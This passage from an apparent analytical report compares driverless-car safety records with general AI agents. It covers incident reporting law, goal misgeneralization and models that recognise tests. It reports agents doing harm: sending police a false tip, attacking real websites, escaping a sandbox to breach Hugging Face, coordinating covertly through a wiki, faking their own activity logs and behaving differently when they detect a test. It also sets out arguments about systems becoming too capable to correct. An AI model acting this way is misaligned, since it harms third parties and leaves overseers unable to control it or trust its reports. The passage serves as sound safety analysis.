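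How the researchers accessed the chatbots may have affected the results. Anthropic responded that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the web interface. The same model can have different instructions and tools in different products, so a test of one product is weaker evidence about another.

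In a larger test by the Washington Post, six chatbots produced more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports frequent errors, including a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. Many of the errors came from websites that also seemed to contain AI-generated mistakes.

Voting rules are a case of concept shift, because the correct answer changes with the date and place. Developers usually handle this by letting the model search the web, much as Waymo gives its cars a map. The model then depends on its sources being right and has to detect when they are wrong.

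Agents can also do things that nobody asked for. On 18 July 2026 a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions barred it from logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but did not mention forms.

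A person would probably have understood that the same restrictions ruled out sending police a false tip. The police form was an unusual case within a very broad task, so it resembles the long tail in driving. Anthropic's report of 9 October described other cases in which models exploited software flaws on outside servers or got around restrictions to reach paid data. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that some of the behaviour occurred during the company's internal use of Claude, not only in tests.

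In a separate group of incidents, models' actual surroundings differed from what they had been told. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes security tests in which Anthropic told models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library.

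Attacking a website may be the right response in a simulated security test but is wrong outside one. More practice at such tests would not have helped the models, because they needed accurate information about where they were. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products, so the incidents do not show how often customers would see such behaviour.

### How well the comparison with driving holds

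Language models and driverless cars both do well on average and sometimes fail in ways that are hard to predict. But they tend to fail in different kinds of situations. Waymo's recalls mostly involved unusual combinations, such as a closed lane on a freeway or an officer directing traffic. *Humanity's First Exam* found that models that can solve research problems in mathematics failed some ordinary questions about counting and colours.

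One likely reason is that language models learn from text and images on almost every subject. This supports Patel's argument that they start with common sense that driving systems had to acquire, and it may be why agents in Rabanser and colleagues' study coped so well with new data formats. But broad training does not guarantee good performance on simple tasks, and users can't predict where a model will fail from how difficult a task is, as they might be able to for a human expert.

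How much an error matters depends on whether someone can reverse it. A programmer can reject a bad code change before it reaches customers, and Rabanser and colleagues credit this kind of review with making coding assistants popular despite their errors. Nobody reviews an answer from a customer-service chatbot before the customer sees it. The same researchers cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. An agent taking actions like these, much like a driverless car, can do harm before anyone can correct its error.

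### Do AI labs have a field-data loop?

AI labs also collect failures, change their systems and test them again. In some ways this is easier than for cars. A lab can rerun a failed question exactly, whereas replaying a driving failure requires simulating other road users. A lab can also replace a model for all its users at once.

Failures may be harder to find in chatbots than in cars. A crash or hard stop shows up in a car's logs, but a conversation in which a chatbot gives the wrong voting deadline looks like any other. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false police tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Outsiders find some failures too. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), Google launched its new exam with a public contest offering $50,000 in prizes for simple tasks that leading models still fail.

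Some of the fixes work like a geofence. After the unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. These restrictions can prevent harm without changing how the model behaves when they are absent.

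There is also evidence that the models themselves have improved. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the failure rate in one test fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview. That is a 31-fold reduction, or about one and a half nines, between models released within six months of each other. Karpathy's estimate for Tesla is 20 to 30 months per nine. In another test, of destructive actions during coding, the rate fell less, from 40–48% for Opus 4.6 to 18–25% for Mythos Preview.

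Both tests deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so their failure rates are much higher than in normal use. Anthropic's monitoring found that fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses got around a restriction. But an agent may produce a thousand responses during a long task. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and errors were independent, about one such task in ten would include a violation.

A fix for one kind of failure may not prevent the next, as Waymo found with freeway closures. Anthropic found that models would resort to blackmail in invented workplace scenarios. The company later reported substantial progress on those tests, but follow-up work found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting on their behalf. These could be new problems or new forms of the old one. The labs' test results don't show how much either kind has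 declined in real use. That would take comparable incident rates from before and after a fix, which no lab publishes.

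## Boundaries and incident counts: what general AI lacks

Waymo's crash rate applies to a specified set of roads and conditions, called an operational design domain (ODD), and outsiders can study the rate because companies have to report crashes. General AI has no boundary as exact as an ODD, and its incident reports can't be used to calculate a rate. Developers and regulators have begun to address both problems, but tasks and harms are harder to define than roads and crashes.

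### Why a prompt has no coordinates

An ODD is useful because a car can measure whether its conditions are met. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, a study of automated valet parking, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) express these conditions in physical units, with light in lux, fog as visibility in metres and speed in kilometres per hour. They also use records of simulated runs to redraw the limits. In one combination of light, fog and sun angle, the revised rule allowed speeds up to about 44 kilometres per hour but not speeds just above that.

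Safety claims about a driverless car hold only inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed to drive in, so the car has to detect when it leaves them. Hodge and colleagues note that for a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere, the ODD would be the whole real world. A general chatbot is in a similar position because it accepts any text.

An embedding model can give a prompt coordinates of a kind by converting it into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. But closeness in these numbers is a poor guide to safety. Driving at 50 kilometres per hour is nearly the same problem as driving at 51, while "delete the test database" and "delete the live database" differ by one word and call for very different levels of care.

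The text that a general AI system receives may also omit the condition that matters, whereas a car has sensors for rain and darkness. The Claude models that attacked real systems during security tests had been told they were in a simulation, and nothing in their instructions could show that this was false. An agent also changes its own conditions as it works. A request to book a trip may start in a calendar and end on an airline payment page that the developers never tested.

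### Deriving a boundary from data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency already applies the idea of an ODD to any AI-based system, according to Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. Experts usually write an ODD by hand early in development, which is difficult when conditions such as weather and landing speed affect each other. Christensen and colleagues derive it from recorded data instead.

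In their method, each recorded condition is a point whose coordinates are measurements such as altitude and speed. A bell-shaped function around each point gives any new condition an affinity between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the condition is to the point. The method combines the affinities as 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, so a condition with affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 to two recorded points, and none to the others, scores 0.7. The condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Developers set the threshold using held-out data and a limit on how many valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, the method narrows the functions around nearby points until the condition's score is low enough.

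Christensen and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and an aviation problem. They deliberately left learned detectors out of it, because a learned detector would need its own safety argument and its own operational design domain. But applying the method to a language model would require an embedding model or some other learned system to supply the coordinates, since there is hardly any alternative with text.

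It is also hard to decide which recorded examples belong inside the boundary. A chatbot's logs record people's requests but don't show which ones it handled safely, so a boundary drawn around all past use would include past failures. Someone would first have to judge a large sample of the answers. A rough boundary could still be useful for sending very unusual requests to a person, but it would probably miss new combinations of familiar elements, which caused several of Waymo's recalls.

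### What AI companies use instead

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, such as writing malware. It is closer to traffic law than to an ODD, because it mainly forbids misuse, and an honest user cannot learn from it which tasks the model does reliably.

With staged access, a small group uses a model before the public can. Waymo also starts with employees, but its cars stay on mapped streets at every stage, whereas early users can bring a chatbot many unrelated tasks. The early stages of AI deployment may also be less protected. Waymo begins automated driving in a new city with a specialist behind the wheel. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that AI labs are likely to use their most capable models internally first and may run them with fewer safeguards.

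Tool permissions are the closest thing general AI has to a geofence. If an agent has no tool for sending email, ordinary software can enforce that limit regardless of the prompt. When Waymo took its cars off the freeways, the new boundary was equally easy to check. But permissions restrict which actions an agent can take, not the situations in which it takes them, so an agent allowed to edit a file can still edit it wrongly.

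A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, is a stricter version of the same idea. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models in a sandbox without internet access. According to Arnold and Llerena, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Driving software does not look for weaknesses in its geofence, but a boundary for a capable agent may also have to withstand the agent's own attempts to get past it.

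A single-purpose product can come much closer to having a true ODD. If a restaurant's chatbot only takes orders from a fixed menu, its developers can list the dishes, record typical background noise and test a large share of likely requests. The driving record is a fairly direct guide to such products, but a weaker one to the same underlying model used as a general agent.

### Stopping at the limit

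A driverless car can usually stop when it reaches the edge of its ODD. Stopping can cause trouble on a freeway or at a busy junction, but it is a sensible default on most streets.

Pausing is usually easier for an agent than for a driverless car because it doesn't block anyone, but it can leave work half-finished. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new system and deletes each old record after copying it. After 6,000 records, it finds a format it cannot interpret. If it continues, it may corrupt the remaining records. If it stops, neither system has a complete list and the company cannot send its bills.

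Database engineers avoid half-finished changes by using transactions, which group several changes so that either all take effect or none does. An agent can do something similar by working on a copy and replacing the original only at the end. It can also leave irreversible steps until last, for example by confirming a new hotel booking before cancelling the old one. But software cannot take back an email that someone has read or a tip sent to the police. Developers of a narrow product can plan a safe stopping point for each task, but a general agent has no fixed list of tasks to plan for.

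### Four requirements for a failure rate

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses driverless cars to warn against treating reports collected for regulators as a measure of performance. A system with more users will produce more incidents than an equally reliable one with fewer. The crash-rate studies of Waymo avoided this mistake because they had a defined event, a duty to report it, a measure of exposure and a human benchmark, all for roughly the same roads.

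| Requirement | Driverless cars | General AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defined event | A crash, or one that causes an injury or sets off an airbag | No common unit, though some laws define serious incidents |
| Duty to report | NHTSA's standing order | State and EU laws, with high thresholds or unclear scope |
| Exposure | Miles, which Waymo publishes | Labs have usage logs but no common measure |
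| Human benchmark | Police records and mileage from the same areas | Available for a few tasks at most |

General AI lacks a defined event to count. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarize news reports of AI incidents, and at least four of its entries appear to describe the Hugging Face breach. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) says that no customer data was stolen. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) added four more platforms and reported that data had been taken. Two more entries followed in August, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) and OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026). The latter attributes the breach to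 a trial of agents that run for days without oversight.

Anyone who counted entries would count one breach four times. NHTSA's crash data also contain duplicates, but these are easier to match because a crash has a time, a place and a vehicle. In the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, the date of the breach had to be inferred from Hugging Face's account.

Even without duplicates, it is unclear what to count. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board that agents were using to coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack. This could count as one incident, because the agents worked together, or as 700, because each broke a rule. A similar problem came up with the Waymo cars that entered the same closed lane on the same day, but there the choice changed the count from seven to one.

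Miles work as a unit of exposure for driverless cars because one mile of city driving is roughly comparable to another. A model's responses are less comparable, since one may be a joke and another a command that deletes a database. The choice of unit can also greatly change the apparent risk. The same behaviour can be described as a violation in one response in 10,000, which a company could make sound reassuring, or in one long task in ten, which a critic could make sound alarming.

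Comparisons of incident rates for cars also depend on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily rather than under a legal requirement. AI labs could likewise publish how many agent tasks they run, broken down by type, such as coding, web browsing and payments. Incident rates would be easier to interpret within each type.

**Human benchmark.** Nobody records how many false tips office workers send to the police per thousand web tasks, or how often programmers delete a live database. Researchers can build a benchmark for narrow work by giving people and agents the same tasks, but this reveals little about very rare errors. Some failures may not need a precise benchmark. Human security testers very rarely attack a stranger's website thinking it is a simulation, so an agent that did this at almost any measurable rate would be worse than they are.

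### California's duty to report

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California then passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use the same definition of these incidents.

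Arnold and Llerena explain that the definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm. The thresholds for harm range from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Driverless car companies must report even injury-free crashes that cause $1,000 of damage.

The fourth category requires no harm, but the model must have used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must have occurred outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot tell whether an event meets these conditions until they have received a report about it.

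The Hugging Face breach was an early test of the law. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The public learned about the breach from the companies and from outside investigators whom OpenAI let in.

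Even a full set of reports might not give outsiders enough to calculate a rate. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the office to omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity from its report to the legislature. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes individual crash reports, which allowed the insurers' researchers to reclassify Waymo's crashes themselves. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the office summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are risk assessments, not counts of events.

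The rules may soon become stricter. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards on 18 November. By then, the state attorney general had also sued OpenAI over the breach, alleging that it lacked adequate safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). The lawsuit may reveal records that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to hand over.

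Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 as a first step that lets the state gather evidence before choosing stricter rules, but they accept that it has to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on whether an event changes what officials know about the risks, and would include losses of control that hurt nobody. To limit the reporting burden, they suggest periodic reports for less urgent events and letting companies combine and anonymize some of them. A low reporting threshold would also make incident rates easier to calculate, because minor events are common enough to count.

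### Two duties in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines these as incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

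The Article 73 duty was to start in August 2026, but in May the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. As of December 2026, therefore, Article 73 probably doesn't apply to any system yet. Once the rules take effect, it will cover a general chatbot or agent only if that system counts as high-risk.

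Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, matters more for now. Their providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI has signed a code of practice that gives providers five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

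Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covered the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that similar incidents in future might not be. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) points out that the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach, so nobody had to settle the question. But the exemption could matter a great deal if labs keep their most capable models for internal use.

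A second OpenAI incident exposed a different gap. For two months in the spring of 2026, the company's agents passed messages to each other through a dormant German wiki, making about 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered the activity, which all existing monitoring had missed. OpenAI later filed a report, but the European Commission would not say when. It is unclear which deadline applied, because nobody has shown measurable harm.

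On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary disclosure scheme, with six reports from the previous six months. Voluntary reports are useful as case studies, but a company that looks harder and discloses more will appear less safe than one that does neither.

### The false police tip as a failure of detection

An incident is counted only if someone notices it. Anthropic took about two months to find and report the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, even though it controlled the model, had assigned the task and had a record of what the model did. Waymo was quicker to notice its first known school-bus violation, which its monitoring picked up within weeks of the faulty software update.

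The tip was hard to detect because submitting a web form is normal behaviour for an agent. A crash usually involves another person who knows that it happened, but the police received text on a form that anyone could fill in, and it may have given no sign that it came from an AI. Hugging Face had a similar problem on a larger scale when it caught an intruder and recognized it as an autonomous agent, but did not know whose it was until OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

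Weak detection also makes trends misleading. Suppose a lab's agents cause 100 incidents a year and the lab detects 20. If it halves the incidents to 50 but improves its monitoring and detects 40 of them, the reported count will double. Crash researchers can correct for unreported injuries because NHTSA estimates how many are missing, but no comparable estimate exists for AI agents.

### Evaluators inside the labs

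An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within a lab and has access to its logs, systems and staff. Embedded evaluators could partly make up for weak reporting laws, since they can examine events that fall below legal reporting thresholds. They could also help estimate how many incidents the lab is missing.

Suppose the lab's monitoring finds 40 incidents. The evaluators search independently and find 30, of which the lab had already found 12, or 40%. If the monitoring caught about 40% of all incidents, the total is about 100. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It underestimates the total if some incidents are hard for both groups to find, and it fails if the lab chooses which logs the evaluators see.

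The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much the terms of access matter. OpenAI gave access to two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, and their report revealed a lot about how the agents had coordinated. But according to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period starting on 26 June, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident, so they could not say whether the company should have stopped the agents sooner.

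Lin and colleagues describe the same tension in driving research, where the company usually holds the best data and has an interest in the result. Federally required crash reports made the insurers' researchers less dependent on Waymo, but SB 53 does not require outside audits of AI labs. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Until a law guarantees access, evaluators need a lab's permission, which the lab can limit or withdraw.

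### Do complete logs solve the problem?

Optimists can reply that AI systems are easier to monitor than cars. A lab can record every prompt, response and action, search those records when it discovers a new kind of failure, and update the model for all users at once. The Philadelphia case partly supports them. Anthropic could trace the tip two months later because the model's actions had left a record, whereas a false tip from a member of the public might never be traced.

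But a log is useful only if someone can find the failure in it. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts in 2026. Suppose one transcript in a million contains a serious incident, and an automated check catches every incident but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other transcripts. The check would flag 481 real incidents and about 481,000 false alarms. One person reviewing them at two minutes each would need about eight years of full-time work. A second automated check could shorten the list, but might also remove real incidents.

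Incident records for general AI may be unreliable because agents can falsify them. According to Mission Local, METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A car's driving software, by contrast, does not edit its crash record. Labs can reduce this risk by storing logs where agents cannot reach them, but they then have another boundary to enforce.

Privacy also makes it harder to count incidents from chat logs. The logs contain medical questions, business plans and other people's secrets, so many users would object to staff or outside evaluators reading them. A lab can publish incident totals without releasing conversations, but outsiders then have to trust how the lab classified them. If the lab has promised a hospital not to keep records, it has no logs from that hospital to search.

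Open-weight models are a more serious exception, because anyone can download and run them on their own computer. The developer receives no logs and cannot withdraw the copies. Waymo can update the software on every car it owns, but an open-weight developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. A failure rate based on the large labs' logs would leave out all this use, including use by people who chose an open model to avoid monitoring.

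Even a perfect log would miss harms that happen outside the conversation. Someone who gets a wrong voting deadline from a chatbot may find out weeks later, or never, and may not connect the missed vote with the chatbot. Researchers can find such errors by asking test questions with known answers, as they did before the midterms. This gives an error rate for the questions they thought to ask, but not the number of people who acted on a wrong answer.

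## Objectives: does the driving record bear on systems that pursue the wrong goal?

Crash counts are useful partly because nobody disputes that a crash is a failure. A robotaxi has to take its passenger to the right destination, obey traffic law and avoid hitting anything. Engineers rarely have to ask what the car should do, even if they struggle to make it do that in fog. General AI systems have no such settled objective, and some researchers fear that a very capable one will pursue a goal its developers never intended. The driving record contains little direct evidence about that danger, but researchers can use it to partly test arguments on both sides.

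### Why cars usually fail at the right goal

Training can do little to change a robotaxi's goal, because the passenger enters the destination and, in Waymo's cars, a separate layer of software checks every planned path. When conditions change, the car therefore usually fails in capability while still pursuing the right goal. Uber's test car did not recognize a woman walking a bicycle outside a crosswalk. Waymo's cars were still heading for the right address when they entered closed freeway lanes. Even the Cruise car was carrying out a safety routine when it dragged a pedestrian.

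Parts of the objective are contested, however. When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the car has to disregard one instruction to follow the other. The law generally gives the officer priority, but the software still has to determine who counts as an officer and how long a gesture applies. This difficulty was behind Waymo's hand-signal recall.

No law specifies how much progress a car should give up for caution. A car will block ambulances if it stops whenever its software is unsure, but it will eventually drive into deep water if it hardly ever stops. Waymo's cars made both mistakes. In December 2025 they waited too long at junctions where the traffic lights were out, and in April 2026 they drove on through a flooded road. Waymo's school-bus fault also involved two reasonable aims, staying stopped and keeping out of the bus's way.

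These conflicts are fairly easy to correct once someone has noticed them. Waymo's engineers could say which aim should have taken priority and write that into the software. Goal misgeneralization is harder to correct because a system may learn a different goal even when its developers specified the right one.

### A coin at the end of every level

The standard example comes from the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the game, giving it a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied a lot, but in training the coin was always at the far right.

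The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and jumped the gaps, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Nobody could have seen the difference during training, because both produced the same score.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from ordinary incompetence by comparing two probabilities for the agent's path τ through a level. p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if a system optimizing some reward produced it, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if a mechanism with no goal produced it. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if the agent earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). An agent stuck against the first wall would also earn little, but its path would not look like the pursuit of a goal.

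More varied training helps only if it varies the right thing. Thousands of different levels taught the agent to handle new obstacles but left its goal ambiguous, because the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using location as a guide until its target could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

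*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why a few varied levels may not be enough. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right and misses that coin still averages 9.99 points out of 10, so correcting it would gain only 0.01 points on average, and training that maximizes the average is unlikely to do so. Regret is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. On the unusual level the regret is 10 points, so a method that minimizes the worst regret will concentrate there. In simple grid worlds, agents trained this way were more likely to keep the intended goal than agents trained on randomized levels, although the methods did not always find the best policy.

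This resembles the long-tail problem in driving, where rare cases also contribute little to an average. The remedy is similar too, because developers have to find or build cases where the two goals lead to different behaviour. They can score such cases automatically in a game, but for a language model that negotiates a contract or runs a research project, someone first has to decide what the right behaviour would have been.

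Another remedy is for the system to detect that conditions have changed and ask for help, as Waymo's cars do when they contact remote staff. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* tests this on CoinRun. The agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level, and the researchers measured its score against how often it did so. They tried several established novelty detectors, including one that looks for disagreement among a group of trained networks and others that learn a boundary around familiar images or around the network's internal responses to them. These detectors did no better than asking for help at random.

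Two simpler methods did better than the detectors. In one, the agent asked for help when its preferred action had a low probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed chance at every step, so it was more likely to ask on levels that took a long time. But the second method works only because standing at the wrong end of a CoinRun level does no harm while the agent waits. Plaut suggests that the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than researchers usually design them to catch. He knows of no systematic study of goal misgeneralization in language models, so it remains unclear how common it is there.

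### The comparison with human evolution

Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants. In the environment where humans evolved, a taste for rich food and a desire for sex helped them do that. Modern people still have these desires, but they also have confectionery and contraception, and few try to have as many children as possible. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to modern people, who are highly competent but use that competence to pursue goals that no longer match what selection favoured.

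*The Problem*, an essay by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), draws a much stronger conclusion about AI. It argues that an AI far more capable than people would very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that if researchers built one with anything like today's methods, the expected result would be human extinction. Its co-authors include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

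Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two AI researchers who reject this conclusion, answer that developers keep training a system on new conditions, as car companies do. Natural selection is very slow by comparison. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, only two or three generations ago, whereas Waymo corrected its school-bus software within eight weeks of the first known violation. Selection also acts only through who has children, while a developer can observe an unwanted behaviour and adjust the system itself.

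Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the decisive shift comes when a system becomes too capable for people to correct. Every earlier correction was made while the system was unable to resist it. Developers cannot safely collect training examples from after the shift, because a system with the wrong goal could prevent further training the first time it had the chance. On this view, a long record of successful corrections does not show that the next one will work.

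The driving record supports Pope and Belrose on one point. Waymo's rate of injury crashes stayed about 80% below the human benchmark while its mileage grew 38-fold and its cars entered new cities, so a developer that keeps testing, restricting and updating a system can bring it safely through many moderate shifts. But those corrections mostly dealt with capability failures that were visible on the road, and the freeway closures show that even visible failures can return after a fix. A system with the wrong goal may behave well as long as doing so serves that goal, which leaves the developer no failure to train on.

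Yudkowsky and Soares can point to the removal of the human driver, because a supervised car's record gave little evidence of how it would perform alone. Plaut likewise treats the change from supervised to unsupervised operation as a distribution shift, and a critical one for a system that behaves well only under supervision. But a car company can reverse this step. Waymo can put specialists back behind the wheel, and it took its cars off the freeways within a day of the failures in May 2026. No car has become harder to switch off as its driving improved. The record therefore contains no example of the shift that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and more safe miles would not make that shift less likely.

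The dispute then depends on whether serious trouble would come with enough warning. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) think that recent events suggest it would. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved while they were still far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. Kapoor and Narayanan would put additional money into control before alignment. Control limits what agents can do, whatever their goals, so it is closer to geofencing a driverless car than to retraining it. But the two admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly abilities such as hacking could improve.

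Even for people who accept that AI systems' good behaviour so far is genuine, it does not settle whether future systems will pursue the wrong goal. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub 2025) argues that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but he is still very worried about future ones.

### Systems that can recognize a test

A driving model uses the same software to handle simulated and real pedestrians, and if it behaves differently between the two, the cause is usually a flaw in the simulation. In the car industry's best-known exception, Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Language models can now detect tests without being programmed to, because test scenarios often contain clues that real work does not.

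In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated.

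*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that mistaken belief explained the attack. The researchers replayed the situation with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

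Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would harm real people. This may be because alignment training carries over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. That would resemble goal misgeneralization, since the models remained competent but pursued something their developers did not intend. The experiment cannot establish the cause, though, because the researchers lacked detailed information about how the companies trained the models.

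A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognized the simulation too often for its results to mean much. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

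A model that detects a test may therefore behave better than usual because it thinks its alignment is being tested, or worse because it concludes that nobody real can get hurt. Either can mislead evaluators, and the arithmetic that works for cars does not apply. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 tests. By the rule of three, its true rate of misbehaviour in such tests is below 0.03%. If it recognized 9,000 of them as tests, only the other 1,000 are evidence of how it behaves when it detects no test, and the limit rises to 0.3%. If it recognized all of them, they set no limit on its rate of misbehaviour in real use.

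More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) described scenarios that the models of the time could not reliably tell from real use. But such scenarios have to keep improving as models get better at recognizing tests.

### Abilities that grow between releases

Better driving makes Waymo's software safer, but greater ability can make a system with the wrong goal less safe. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring them. Better predictions should reduce capability failures, but if the scoring is systematically wrong, they also make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. The usual ways of improving generalization may therefore fail or do harm.

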